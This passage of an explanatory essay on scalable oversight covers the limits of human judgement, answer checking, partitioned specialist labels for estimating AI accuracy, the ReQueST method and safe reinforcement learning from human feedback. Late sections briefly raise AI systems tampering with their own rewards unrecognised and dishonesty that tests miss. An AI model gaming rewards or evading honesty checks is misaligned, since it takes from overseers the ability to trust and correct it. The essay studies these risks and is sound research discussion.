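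This differs from the errors in the experiments on pilots, programmers and chess players. A drone steered the wrong way hits a tree, but if the player shuts down the game, nothing that happens next will show whether that was wrong. Without an agreed answer, researchers can't calculate an error rate, compare confidence with accuracy, or tell whether a majority is wise or biased. They can test consistency, for example by wording the same choice in two ways, but people can consistently give an answer they would reject after more thought.

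One objection is that someone's values can't be wrong if they are the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but thought that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A value with a deep philosophical justification seems more worth following than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and an arbitrary reaction to an alien situation seems closer to the second kind. Another objection is that people can reason about situations their instincts can't handle, and that human reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction.

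Dai argues by analogy and does not measure how far human values can be extended beyond familiar situations. The analogy suggests that better data alone would not be enough. Dai proposed building AI that aims at what people would conclude if they could think in a safe, familiar environment. But those idealised people would be judging strange situations from a distance, and people living in those situations might judge them better.

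### Four reasons for optimism

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Checking works when the answer comes with evidence that would expose a mistake and that the checker can understand, as with a formal proof. Research ideas usually lack such evidence. In the study by Si and colleagues, the only dependable check was to carry the idea out, which took far longer than writing it down. Debates and AI-written critiques are meant to supply the missing evidence, with mixed results so far.

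People can also break unfamiliar work into familiar parts. This works only if each part is easier to judge than the whole and someone knows how to combine the judgements. A long calculation meets both conditions, but small chances of error add up. If an argument depends on all 50 of its steps, and a reviewer has an independent 98% chance of judging each step correctly, the chance of judging all 50 correctly is only about 36%.

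A safety assessment may meet neither condition. One part might be judging how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten studies that repeat one measurement. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods of breaking up tasks, including debate, don't handle this well. Similarly, the 737 MAX crews had procedures for the individual alerts but not for the combination.

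Iteration can correct errors that reviewers miss. For example, physicists gave up the aether after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But that record depends on people finding errors early enough, and with little enough damage, to try again. If they released a powerful misaligned system, they could find the error too late and after too much damage. Carlsmith and Bowkis may both be right, because people could evaluate single experiments well and still misjudge what a hundred of them imply about a system that doesn't exist yet.

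The last hope is that people will say when they can't judge a question reliably. This requires their confidence to match their accuracy on that kind of question. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), experts were more likely to be right when they were confident, but they were predicting results in their own field. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident in their code. A person who finds a false moral argument completely convincing won't abstain either.

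### Asking specialists what the answer is not

Supervisors who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some wrong answers. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such statements.

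Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer, and if not, they can rule out one option.

Consider only the questions where the specialist says no, and let *A* be the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right, it never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, its choice is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong options as far as the specialist's answer is concerned, so it matches the ruled-out one with probability 1/(*K* − 1). The share of AI answers that avoid the ruled-out option is therefore

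*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1),

and rearranging gives

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

For example, suppose there are four options and specialists rule one out on each of 300 questions. The AI chose the ruled-out option 30 times, so *q* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Counting errors gives the same result. Each wrong answer has a one in three chance of being ruled out, so 30 ruled-out answers imply about 90 errors in total, or 30% of the questions. The method doesn't identify the other 60 wrong answers.

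These weaker labels give a less precise estimate, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points here, compared with 2.6 for 300 questions with known answers. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* weaker ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 in this example, but 71 with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

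Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on standard exams by generating the specialists' statements from the known answers. They used as many weak labels as they would have used ordinary ones, 120 for GPQA and 300 for the others.

| Exam | Accuracy using all known answers | Estimate from ruled-out options | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points |
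| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 points |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 points |
| MATH | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 points |

Combining weak labels with a few ordinary ones made the estimates more stable. The researchers also used the weak labels to choose between automatically generated designs for organising AI agents, and the chosen designs did better than hand-made ones on three tests. However, for each test they tried two versions of the weak-label signal and reported the better result.

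No real specialists took part, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how well people can do the job. The method assumes that specialists recognise every case in their own field, however unusual. If specialists in the example wrongly rejected 10% of the cases that belong to them, the estimate for an AI that is right 70% of the time would fall to about 64%, because the AI loses credit when it is right and the specialist is wrong. An unusual case of heart disease could cause this error. The method also needs a list of options that contains the right answer, so it can't assess a kind of answer nobody has thought of.

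### Asking about situations before they happen

A developer can also ask people about dangerous situations in advance, when nobody is in danger and there is time to think. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose a method called ReQueST for this:

1. Train a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions.
2. Use it to generate imaginary behaviour.
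3. Ask a person to mark each moment as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train a second model to predict those answers, and repeat from step 2.
5. Let the learner act in the real environment, guided by both models.

The imaginary behaviour is chosen to be informative. It includes behaviour that the second model rates highly, so that the person can catch mistakes the learner would otherwise exploit. It also includes behaviour that the model rates badly or with little certainty, and behaviour unlike any in its training data. Familiar cases may not be enough to reveal what a person values. Someone who judges actions by their results and someone who follows strict rules will agree about a runaway train when one track is empty, but they may disagree if diverting it would kill one person to save several. Asking about the second case reveals the difference, although if Dai is right, people's answers to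 stranger cases may not deserve much trust.

In a simple navigation task, the trained system recognised every unsafe state and never entered one, while systems trained only on real experience failed 75% of the time. But the "users" were programs that always gave the right answer. The experiments also showed that the most informative imaginary scenes can be hard to interpret, as blurred digits were for people. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when it kept to realistic scenes.

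Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the same idea with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a virtual arena, and rating imaginary clips of an agent collecting apples took another 10 hours. The resulting agent had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents in training than one trained by ordinary trial and error, which fell off the edge of the arena more than 900 times before learning to avoid it. Nearly all of the incidents in the feedback-trained agent's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. That agent collected two of the three apples on average, compared with all three for the trial-and-error agent.

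This method makes the supervisor's job easier because someone watching an imaginary drone flight only has to recognise a crash, not know which way to turn. The predictive model has to identify what leads to the crash. In the apple experiment, the model still did this after the researchers removed every recording of an unsafe state from its training data, with no significant loss of safety. But falling off an edge is an easy danger to recognise. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find harmful ways of tampering with their own rewards that people can't recognise. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar concern about long-term decisions, such as running a public transport system.

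### Giving more weight to better judges

If some supervisors are better than others, a developer could give their answers more weight. In the study of paired research ideas, using only the best of the five specialists on each topic raised accuracy from 48.9% to 60.0%, but this increase is no evidence that any of them had real skill. Wen and colleagues chose the best specialists by their scores on the same questions, and they present the figure only as an upper limit. With about nine questions per topic, the best of five people answering by coin toss would score about 69% on average.

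A fair test would choose the specialists using one set of questions and score them on another. Even then, specialists who score well may not do well on unfamiliar work, just as weights for combining human and AI judgements did not always work well on a new topic.

The most accurate judge in the study of research ideas was an AI system. The underlying model, GPT-4.1, did no better than chance until Wen and colleagues trained it on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons. The trained system was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs that the specialists judged, seven more pairs than the specialists got right by majority vote. It was also right on 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on measured results can match or beat leading general-purpose ones. The paper covers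 only research on language processing and doesn't establish how much such a model would help people choose ideas.

A developer can train a judge this way only where reliable results already exist. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If those tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the model can predict every test result correctly and still miss the same kinds.
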